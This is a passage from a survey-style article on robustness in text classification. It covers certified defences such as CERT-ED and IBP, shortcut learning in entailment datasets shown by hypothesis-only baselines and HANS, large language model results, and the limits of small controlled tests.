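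*CERT-ED* extends the method to text and to more than two classes, with RoBERTa as the classifier. On AG's News, with 80% of the words deleted, clean accuracy was 93.33% and the median certificate covered two words. This means that for at least half of the test texts, inserting, deleting or replacing up to two words in total should not change the label. A typo inside a word counts as replacing that word, so the certificate also covers typos in up to two words, as long as they don't add or remove spaces. This result is much stronger than the 13.93% that LipsLev verified for two character edits, and the model is more accurate.

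The guarantee is weaker. Trying every possible pattern of deletions would take too long, so *CERT-ED* estimates the vote from samples, using 1,000 to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. It also applies only to the vote, so the same RoBERTa model run once on a text has no guarantee.

RanMASK, the older method used as a baseline for *CERT-ED*, hides random words behind a mask symbol instead of deleting them. It was slightly more accurate on AG's News, with 93.91% and the same median of two words, but its certificates cover only replacements, so they don't hold if even one word is inserted. *CERT-ED* was more accurate on the other four datasets, which all have longer texts, and about three times as fast.

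Random deletion also helps against attacks that make well over the certified number of edits. On 1,000 AG's News texts, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 22.1% for plain RoBERTa, 48.5% for RanMASK, which hid 90% of the words, and 56.1% for *CERT-ED*, which deleted 90%. The scores for both defences may be somewhat too high, because the researchers stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. Both defences run the model 100 times for every answer, so an attack can make fewer attempts in that time.

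Random deletion can give poor results if the classifier has never trained on texts with missing pieces. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it on their character-level networks, deleting 90% of the characters. On AG's News, clean accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and verified accuracy for one edit fell from 38.80% to 4.60%. On SST-2, verified accuracy rose from 14.57% to 22.40%, but clean accuracy fell by more than ten points. Huang, Marchant and colleagues recommend training on deleted text for this reason, so the comparison puts the method at a disadvantage.

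A certificate can also cover edits that should change the answer. Huang, Marchant and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier has a certificate for one replaced word, it must give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label is wrong. Replacing a single character can cause the same problem, as when "The film is not worth seeing" becomes "The film is now worth seeing". LipsLev's rule allows this replacement, but the keyboard rule doesn't. Such small edits rarely change a topic label, so a large certificate is more clearly desirable on AG's News than on SST or MNLI.

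### The cost in accuracy and the limits on model size

Every method here lowers accuracy on unaltered text, though by very different amounts. The second accuracy in the table is for the network or vote that the method's guarantees cover.

| Method | Dataset | Ordinary model | With guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, keyboard typos | AG's News | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| IBP, keyboard typos | SST | 79.8% | 74.2% |
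| IBP, synonyms | IMDB | 89% | 81% |
| LipsLev | SST-2 | 87.2% | 66.6% |
| *CERT-ED* | AG's News | 94.84% | 93.33% |
| *CERT-ED* | IMDB | 93.47% | 88.26% |

The loss is smaller for news topics than for sentiment in both pairs of rows that can be compared, which is consistent with the greater redundancy of news texts.

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the training method. The robust IMDB network of Jia and colleagues labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower share than the ordinary network got right on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Increasing LipsLev from one convolutional layer to four lowered its clean and verified accuracy on AG's News and SST-2, probably because the training signal weakens as it passes back through the layers.

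Depth is an even bigger problem for IBP. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT, because the limits widen exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method reached a verified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, but only against word substitutions. The paper also found that SAFER, an earlier method based on random word substitutions, gained some robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. It attributes this to the substitutions, which connect many words with unrelated meanings.

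Researchers have also proved robustness for transformers using bounds that track how a layer's values depend on each other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite two such methods, from 2020 and 2021, both for synonym substitutions, but leave transformers to future work in their 2025 paper. For images, other researchers have redesigned transformers so that a Lipschitz constant exists, or calculated one that holds only near a given image. Doing the same for text would require a way to handle insertions, deletions and the tokenizer.

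Random deletion avoids these obstacles because it needs only the classifier's answers, so in principle it would work for a large language model behind a paid service. But at 5,000 answers per text, certifying the AG's News test set would take 38 million queries. The model would also have to recognise the topic of a news item from about eight of its 38 words. RoBERTa was trained to do this on 108,000 texts with most of their words removed. A language model given only an instruction has had no such training, and a classifier that is often wrong about the shortened texts rarely produces a lead large enough to certify anything.

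## What the scores say about other text

A classifier can give the right answer under every allowed edit and still rely on the wrong evidence. For example, an MNLI model could predict the label from only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis, without using the first, the premise. No edit to the premise could change its prediction, so its verified accuracy against such edits would equal its clean accuracy. In 2018, two groups of researchers built such models to measure their accuracy.

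### Guessing entailment from half the pair

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same with an LSTM (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018).

| | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | SNLI |
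|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 35.4% | 35.2% | 34.3% |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 53.9% | 52.3% | 67.0% |
| LSTM, hypothesis only | 55.5% | 55.2% | 69.0% |

The models use shortcuts, which are features that predict the label within a dataset but aren't part of the task itself. These shortcuts come from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. An easy way to write a false sentence is to deny something, so "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" are signs of contradiction. To write a sentence that might be true, workers often added a detail or a reason, so "popular" and "because" are signs of a neutral pair. When a sentence had to be true, they used vaguer words, such as "some" instead of an exact number or "animal" instead of "dog".

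The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this. Their example premise described two dogs running through a field, and its hypotheses were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. "Outdoors" and "animal" later turned out to be among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI.

Poliak and colleagues found "Nobody" 52 times in SNLI hypotheses, always in contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, because the photographs described in SNLI usually show people doing something. But even the most common of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI appears in only 7.6% of the contradictory hypotheses, so a classifier has to combine many weak clues.

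Knowledge of the world, rather than a quirk of the dataset, can explain some correct guesses. In another dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested, the model correctly labeled "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false, which anyone could do without a premise. But such knowledge can't explain why "nobody" should signal a contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had not. They tested three models that read both sentences. One was ESIM, which matches words across the two sentences and was among the best models of 2017. It scored 86.2% on the easy matched MNLI pairs and 59.3% on the hard ones. DIIN, the best of the three, scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

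The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on shortcuts. The gap probably makes this reliance look greater than it is, because the hard pairs are also likely to include more of the doubtful labels and unusual sentences. A model that used only the same clues as fastText would have got almost all the hard pairs wrong, so ESIM must also have learned something from the premise.

Removing the easy pairs doesn't solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Easy pairs also contain real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across the labels.

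*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can still guess the labels from the hypothesis alone when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did much better on those from other language models than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses may share patterns that differ from those in people's writing.

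Another approach is to change the training. In product-of-experts training, a model learns together with a hypothesis-only model, and pairs that the hypothesis-only model can solve count for less. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this improved accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. The small gain is not surprising, because the SNLI test set contains the same clues as the training set, and using them raises a model's score. To find out whether a model depends on a shortcut, researchers need examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

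### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced such a test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). NLI, or natural language inference, is another name for the entailment task. In one HANS pair, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it.

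HANS tests three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before. The last column of the table shows how many MNLI training pairs agree with each shortcut and how many contradict it.

| Shortcut | What it treats as entailed | Example where it fails | For and against in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
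| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete branch of the premise's grammar tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

Training on MNLI thus favors the shortcuts. Even the 261 exceptions may not prevent a model from learning them, because 133 of those exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. The model could learn those 133 as a separate pattern and still rely on overlap for everything else.

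For HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. The nouns and verbs fit together in any combination, so a model can't pick the answer based on which event is more plausible. Every verb appears at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the constructions that HANS uses. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

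The researchers trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The last three columns show accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails. Guessing would give 50% on these pairs.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses a grammar tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
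| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

When the shortcut gave the right answer, all four models scored between 93% and 100%. They answered "entailment" almost every time.

Accuracy varies widely between templates, which the averages don't show. BERT correctly classified 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. Its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis swapped the two people, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

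HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers answered 76% of the questions correctly, after the researchers excluded the 105 of 200 participants who got a simple control question wrong. In another study, human accuracy on MNLI was 92%. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they were probably not relying on the shortcuts.

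Earlier work had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues suspected that its errors on HANS came mostly from the training data. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT's score then rose to almost 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT still did well on sentences that begin with "probably" or "certainly". But it scored 0% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the hypothesis follows from the premise. The added training pairs included passive sentences only where the hypothesis didn't follow, so BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another. On a separate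 dataset of comparisons between animals and people, the added training raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### HANS scores since 2019

BERT trained on MNLI still fails HANS. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes a way to find and check shortcuts, reports scores of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of non-entailed pair, averaged over three training runs. Product-of-experts training raised them to 54.3%, 15.3% and 29.0%. The 54.3% score has a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, so the same method can succeed or fail depending on the random starting point. A third method, LEACE, reached 35.8% on subsequences but made the model reject many valid inferences, which lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs to 72%. The best method scored only 65.0% on HANS overall, where always answering "entailment" gives 50%.

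*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested large language models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each shortcut and 3,000 MNLI pairs. The table shows results when the models received only an instruction. The second column is the average over the three kinds of entailed pair, and the last three columns cover the non-entailed pairs.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
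|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 82.6% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 53.5% | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 54.3% | 98.2% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 57.7% | 68.8% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |

GPT-4 and BERT had nearly the same accuracy on MNLI, about 85%, but GPT-4 did far better on HANS. GPT-4 learned from much more text, and it didn't learn the task from MNLI's labelled pairs. Mistral-7B scored almost as high as GPT-4 in the last three columns, but it recognised only about half of the entailed pairs, so part of its success comes from a tendency to answer "not entailed".

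Adding examples to the instruction can make a model perform worse. With three random MNLI pairs before the question, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored below 4% on all three kinds of non-entailed pair and almost 100% on entailed ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, with or without such examples. The Llama results support this only with examples. Without them, the 70-billion-parameter model did much better than the 13-billion-parameter one on two of the three shortcuts.

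Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 94.0% on constituents but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on subsequences.

GPT-4 did worse on another test from the same study, in which Yuan and colleagues added an obvious truth containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of MNLI hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The addition doesn't logically change the label, although some readers might call a pair neutral when the premise doesn't mention colours. GPT-4 may have associated negation with contradiction, as the classifiers of 2018 did, or it may have applied a stricter standard for what the premise supports.

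Newer models have replaced all of these, but a high score from a newer model on one form of a task may not carry over to another. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% on one version of a reasoning test and 65% on the other, while GPT-5 answered every question correctly in both.

A model can also lose points on entailment by following formal logic where people wouldn't. "The letter is in the drawer" logically entails "The letter is in the drawer or on the moon", but hardly anyone would draw that conclusion. MNLI's labels reflect everyday judgement, because its workers had to decide what was definitely correct from the premise and their knowledge of the world. According to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), models trained to reason at length agree with everyday judgement much less often when it differs from formal logic.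 They often agree less than ordinary models built on the same base.

Contamination makes high scores on old pairs harder to interpret, since a model may have been trained on them with their labels. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests the same models on altered entailment pairs and tries to determine whether their robustness comes from training on the data or from shortcuts in it. It also includes newly written pairs that cannot have been in any of the models' training data.

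### Edits that should change the answer

HANS uses artificial sentences about a small cast of doctors, actors and judges, while a contrast set starts from real test items. Someone who knows the task makes small edits to each item so that the correct label changes, and the model has to label both versions correctly. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, lists contrast sets among the methods that researchers developed in response to shortcuts.

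For sentiment, a contrast set could include the SST sentence about "Roger Dodger" with "most" and with "least". Socher and colleagues tried an early version of this idea in 2013 with negated sentences. For entailment, a contrast set could pair "A woman is playing the violin on a stage" with both "A woman is playing an instrument" and "A woman is playing a flute". A model that relies on the word "woman" or the general topic will get one of the two wrong.

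Researchers can also use such rewrites in training. If most reviews mentioning a certain director are positive, a classifier may treat the director's name as praise. When the training set also contains each of these reviews rewritten with the opposite verdict, the name appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. Gururangan and colleagues recommended this kind of balance, but the HANS experiments show that balancing one clue can introduce another if the rewrites are too uniform.

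A model can score well on ordinary robustness tests by ignoring changes in meaning, and contrast sets detect this failure. For example, a classifier that gives every text the same label is perfectly robust to edits, but it never labels both texts in a contrasting pair correctly. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* cites several studies that found less extreme cases, in which models trained on MNLI and other GLUE tasks often gave the same label after the words had been shuffled. If a perturbation set allowed shuffling, those models would look robust, even though a reader could no longer tell from a shuffled sentence who did what to whom.

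The same problem affects some proofs of robustness. *CERT-ED* certifies news topics by taking a vote over copies of a text with 80% of the words deleted. Such a copy would keep one or two of the seven words in "The doctor was paid by the actor". A vote over fragments that short cannot establish who paid whom, so a method that works well for topics is a poor fit for entailment.

### New genres and new datasets

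Researchers usually divide one dataset at random into training and test texts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection in three languages, points out that such a split can't reveal a shortcut because both parts contain it. ESIM's scores in the original MNLI paper by Williams and colleagues suggest that MNLI has the same problem, even though five of its genres appear only in the validation and test sets.

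| ESIM trained on | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.3% | 72.1% | 60.7% |
| SNLI | not reported | not reported | 86.7% |
| Both | 72.4% | 71.9% | 79.7% |

The model trained on MNLI was 0.2 points less accurate on unfamiliar genres than on familiar ones, but its accuracy fell by more than 11 points on SNLI's image captions. On those captions, it was 26 points less accurate than the model trained on SNLI. By this comparison, the shift between genres built into MNLI is very mild.

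A competition that year gave the same result. In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) compared entries from five teams. None scored more than one point lower on the mismatched pairs than on the matched ones, and some scored slightly higher. The organisers took this as a sign that the systems had learned "reasonably domain-independent representations" of meaning.

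A small difference between a model's matched and mismatched scores on MNLI may not show that it understands new genres, because its shortcuts could work there too. The premises come from ten genres, but the same group of crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all of them, with similar instructions, and their habits carry over from one genre to the next. When fastText was given only the hypotheses, it guessed 53.9% of the matched labels and 52.3% of the mismatched ones correctly.

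Some of the genres are also quite similar. Williams and colleagues trained a simple model only on telephone conversations, and it scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point higher than on telephone conversations. How difficult a genre was mattered more than whether the model had trained on it. ESIM's lowest score, 67.9%, was on articles from *Slate*, a genre in its training data, while it scored 74.7% on fundraising letters, which it hadn't seen in training.

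The two datasets can follow different conventions for the same kind of pair, so a model that applies one correctly can lose points under the other. Part of the loss on SNLI is therefore not a failure to understand captions. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat. That reading is natural in SNLI, whose workers described photographs, but nothing in a sentence from a government report suggests it.

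Adding some labelled examples from the new source to the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy. When Williams and colleagues added a random 15% of the SNLI pairs to each round of training, ESIM's accuracy on SNLI rose by 19 points, while its accuracy on MNLI barely changed. Someone applying a classifier to a new kind of text may therefore gain more from labelling some of that text than from choosing the model with the best MNLI score.

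Character-level networks played a small part in the 2017 competition. The winning team combined pretrained word vectors with vectors that a convolutional network computed from each word's characters. The last-place team also used character input, and another team found that adding it made no difference. The entries differ in too many other ways to show whether character input helped with unfamiliar genres.

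Scores on MNLI's two halves are also weak evidence of how well a model handles later text. The telephone conversations are from 1990 and 1991, the *Slate* articles from 1996 to 2000, and the report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 from 2004. The fiction dates from 2010 or earlier. A classifier could do equally well on both halves and still have trouble with events, products and expressions that appeared afterwards. News topic classification is probably affected even more, because the companies and politicians in the headlines keep changing.

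Models trained on news datasets may also learn to recognise publishers. If all the false articles in a collection come from a few websites, their house style gives away the label. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* cites earlier work in which fake-news detectors based on writing style became much less accurate once an article's origin no longer indicated whether it was true. It also cites a study in which the ranking of fake-news classifiers depended strongly on how they were tested, and which recommended keeping each news source entirely in either the training or the test set. The audit itself tests how well a model can do with only an article's metadata. If metadata alone is enough for a high score, the benchmark needs checking, however good the model is.

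A proof of robustness doesn't show whether a network relies on such a shortcut. Abad Rocamora and colleagues proved that, for most texts in the Fake-News dataset, no single edit could make their network's answer wrong. Those proofs would be just as valid if the network had learned to recognise a website's style, because a single typo wouldn't hide that style. AG's News could have a similar problem, since some of its sources probably cover mainly one topic.

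*When Benchmarks Mislead* found a simpler shortcut, the length of the text. Length is also a clue in SNLI, where half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words and punctuation marks in total are neutral. The study recommends three checks: accuracy on unseen texts from the same dataset, accuracy on at least one other dataset without further training, and a test in which length can't explain the result. Few of the robustness studies on SST, AG's News and MNLI include the second check.

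### Errors that people make

An artificial perturbation set can stand in for real errors only if it contains them. Some ordinary examples show how often it doesn't:

| What someone writes | Standard form | Character edits | Allowed by the keyboard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "definately" | "definitely" | 1 | no |
| "freind" | "friend" | 2 | no |
| "The plot was week" | "The plot was weak" | 1 | no |
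| "f r e e" | "free" | 3 | no |
| "It ain't worth nothing" | "It isn't worth anything" | 4 | no |

The keyboard rule of Huang and colleagues covers hitting one particular neighbouring key by mistake, but not spelling a word as it sounds ("definately") or typing letters in the wrong order. A rule that allows any two character edits includes all three of these errors, but most of the strings it allows are ones that no one would type. Accuracy over that set depends on the most harmful version of a text, however rare, so it can differ from accuracy on real text, where common errors have more effect.

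When speech recognition makes an error, it usually produces a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "week" for "weak". HotFlip's rules for AG's News exclude these errors because the result is a known word, and synonym attacks exclude them because the two words have different meanings, so a model could pass both tests and still fail on transcripts.

A classifier may wrongly treat dialect as an error. In "It ain't worth nothing", both negations express the same negative opinion, but a model trained on standard English could treat them as cancelling out. This is a difference in grammar, which typo tests and word-for-word synonym tests don't change.

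Deliberate misspelling is closer to an attack, because someone sending spam or posting abusive comments can try different spellings until one gets through. Worst-case accuracy is the right measure for this kind of text, but the usual edit budgets are too small, because the writer can put spaces between the letters of every suspicious word as long as people can still read the message.

In Belinkov and Bisk's translation study, training on wrong-key typos helped little with real misspellings, so a good score on one kind of typo is at most a weak sign of robustness to another. Yang and colleagues also found no consistent link between robustness to chosen edits and accuracy on text from unfamiliar sources.

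### What small controlled tests can do

Small artificial tests are still useful. A claim that a model is robust applies to every text in some set, so a few failures are enough to refute it. HANS is therefore useful even though it doesn't resemble any text that people want to classify. BERT's failure to tell who called whom challenged the view that its 84% on MNLI proved it understood sentences. The exact checks by Huang and colleagues worked in the same way, by finding typos that HotFlip had missed.

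Small tests are also good for comparing methods, because researchers can change one thing at a time. McCoy and colleagues kept BERT's design the same and changed 8% of its training data, so the improvement on HANS must have come from the data. By contrast, a company that switches to a new model and sees fewer complaints can't tell how much of the drop came from the model, its training data or a change in its users.

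Controlled tests can also help explain how a model works. Since each HANS template isolates one construction, a researcher can look for the part of a network that handles it. *The Heuristic Core* (2024), for example, uses HANS to study how smaller networks inside BERT generalise. This kind of work is easier with character-level networks, because researchers can read some of what a network has learned directly from its filter weights, as Belinkov and Bisk did.

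These tests only find weaknesses that someone has thought of. HANS covers three shortcuts, and a model that passes it may use a fourth. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that tools for examining a network's internal workings could find shortcuts that nobody has suspected and measure how much the network uses them. It classes shortcuts as a problem of internal validity, meaning that the score doesn't measure the intended ability even on the benchmark itself. External validity is whether a result carries over to other texts. A score could have internal but not external validity if, for example, the model reasons well about English image captions but badly about contracts.

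### Claims about use that need other evidence

Long documents are one case that scores on these datasets don't cover. The 2015 character-level network takes at most 1,014 characters, so it would miss most of a three-page letter. Edits to the missed text couldn't change its output, but any useful information there would be lost too. A model that processes the whole letter still has to pick out the passages that matter, which is hardly a problem in a 40-word news summary.

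Other languages need separate tests because both the models and the errors differ. The 70-character alphabet of the 2015 network has no accented letters, and the network would encode a Greek text almost entirely as zeros. Models that read bytes accept any script, but they may not handle every language equally well. Even the ranking of systems can change, as it did between German and Czech in the translation experiments. Shortcuts may also go unnoticed for longer in languages with few datasets. *When Benchmarks Mislead* found the length shortcut in Urdu, where nobody had reported it before.

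These test sets are far too small to measure rare errors with serious consequences. Even if a model made no mistakes on all 872 SST-2 validation sentences, its error rate could be as high as 0.34% at 95% confidence, or 3,400 errors a day for a service that handles a million texts daily. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, whether the model has misjudged a film review or missed a threat of violence.

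High accuracy on balanced classes can also hide how often a classifier would be wrong when it flags something rare. In AG's News, each topic makes up a quarter of the test set. Suppose instead that one message in 1,000 contains a threat, and that a classifier labels 95% of threats and 95% of harmless messages correctly. Among 100,000 messages, it would flag 95 of the 100 threats along with 4,995 harmless messages. Its accuracy would be 95%, but fewer than 2% of the messages it flagged would be threats.

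People who want to influence an automatic decision can also add flawed arguments to a text, and a test limited to typos and synonyms would miss a model's weakness to them. In the main test by Hu and colleagues, using synonyms, paraphrasing and reordering the options each overturned at most 9.1% of a model's correct decisions, while adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer overturned 77.2%.

Classification scores are least informative about systems that write text. A sentiment classifier has two possible answers, so a test can check whether an edit to the input changes the answer. Comparing the wording of a summary before and after a typo in the input would penalise harmless rewording and could easily miss a single wrong figure. For generated text, researchers have to define which differences count as errors and then check the output for them, which they don't need to do when a dataset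 has fixed labels.
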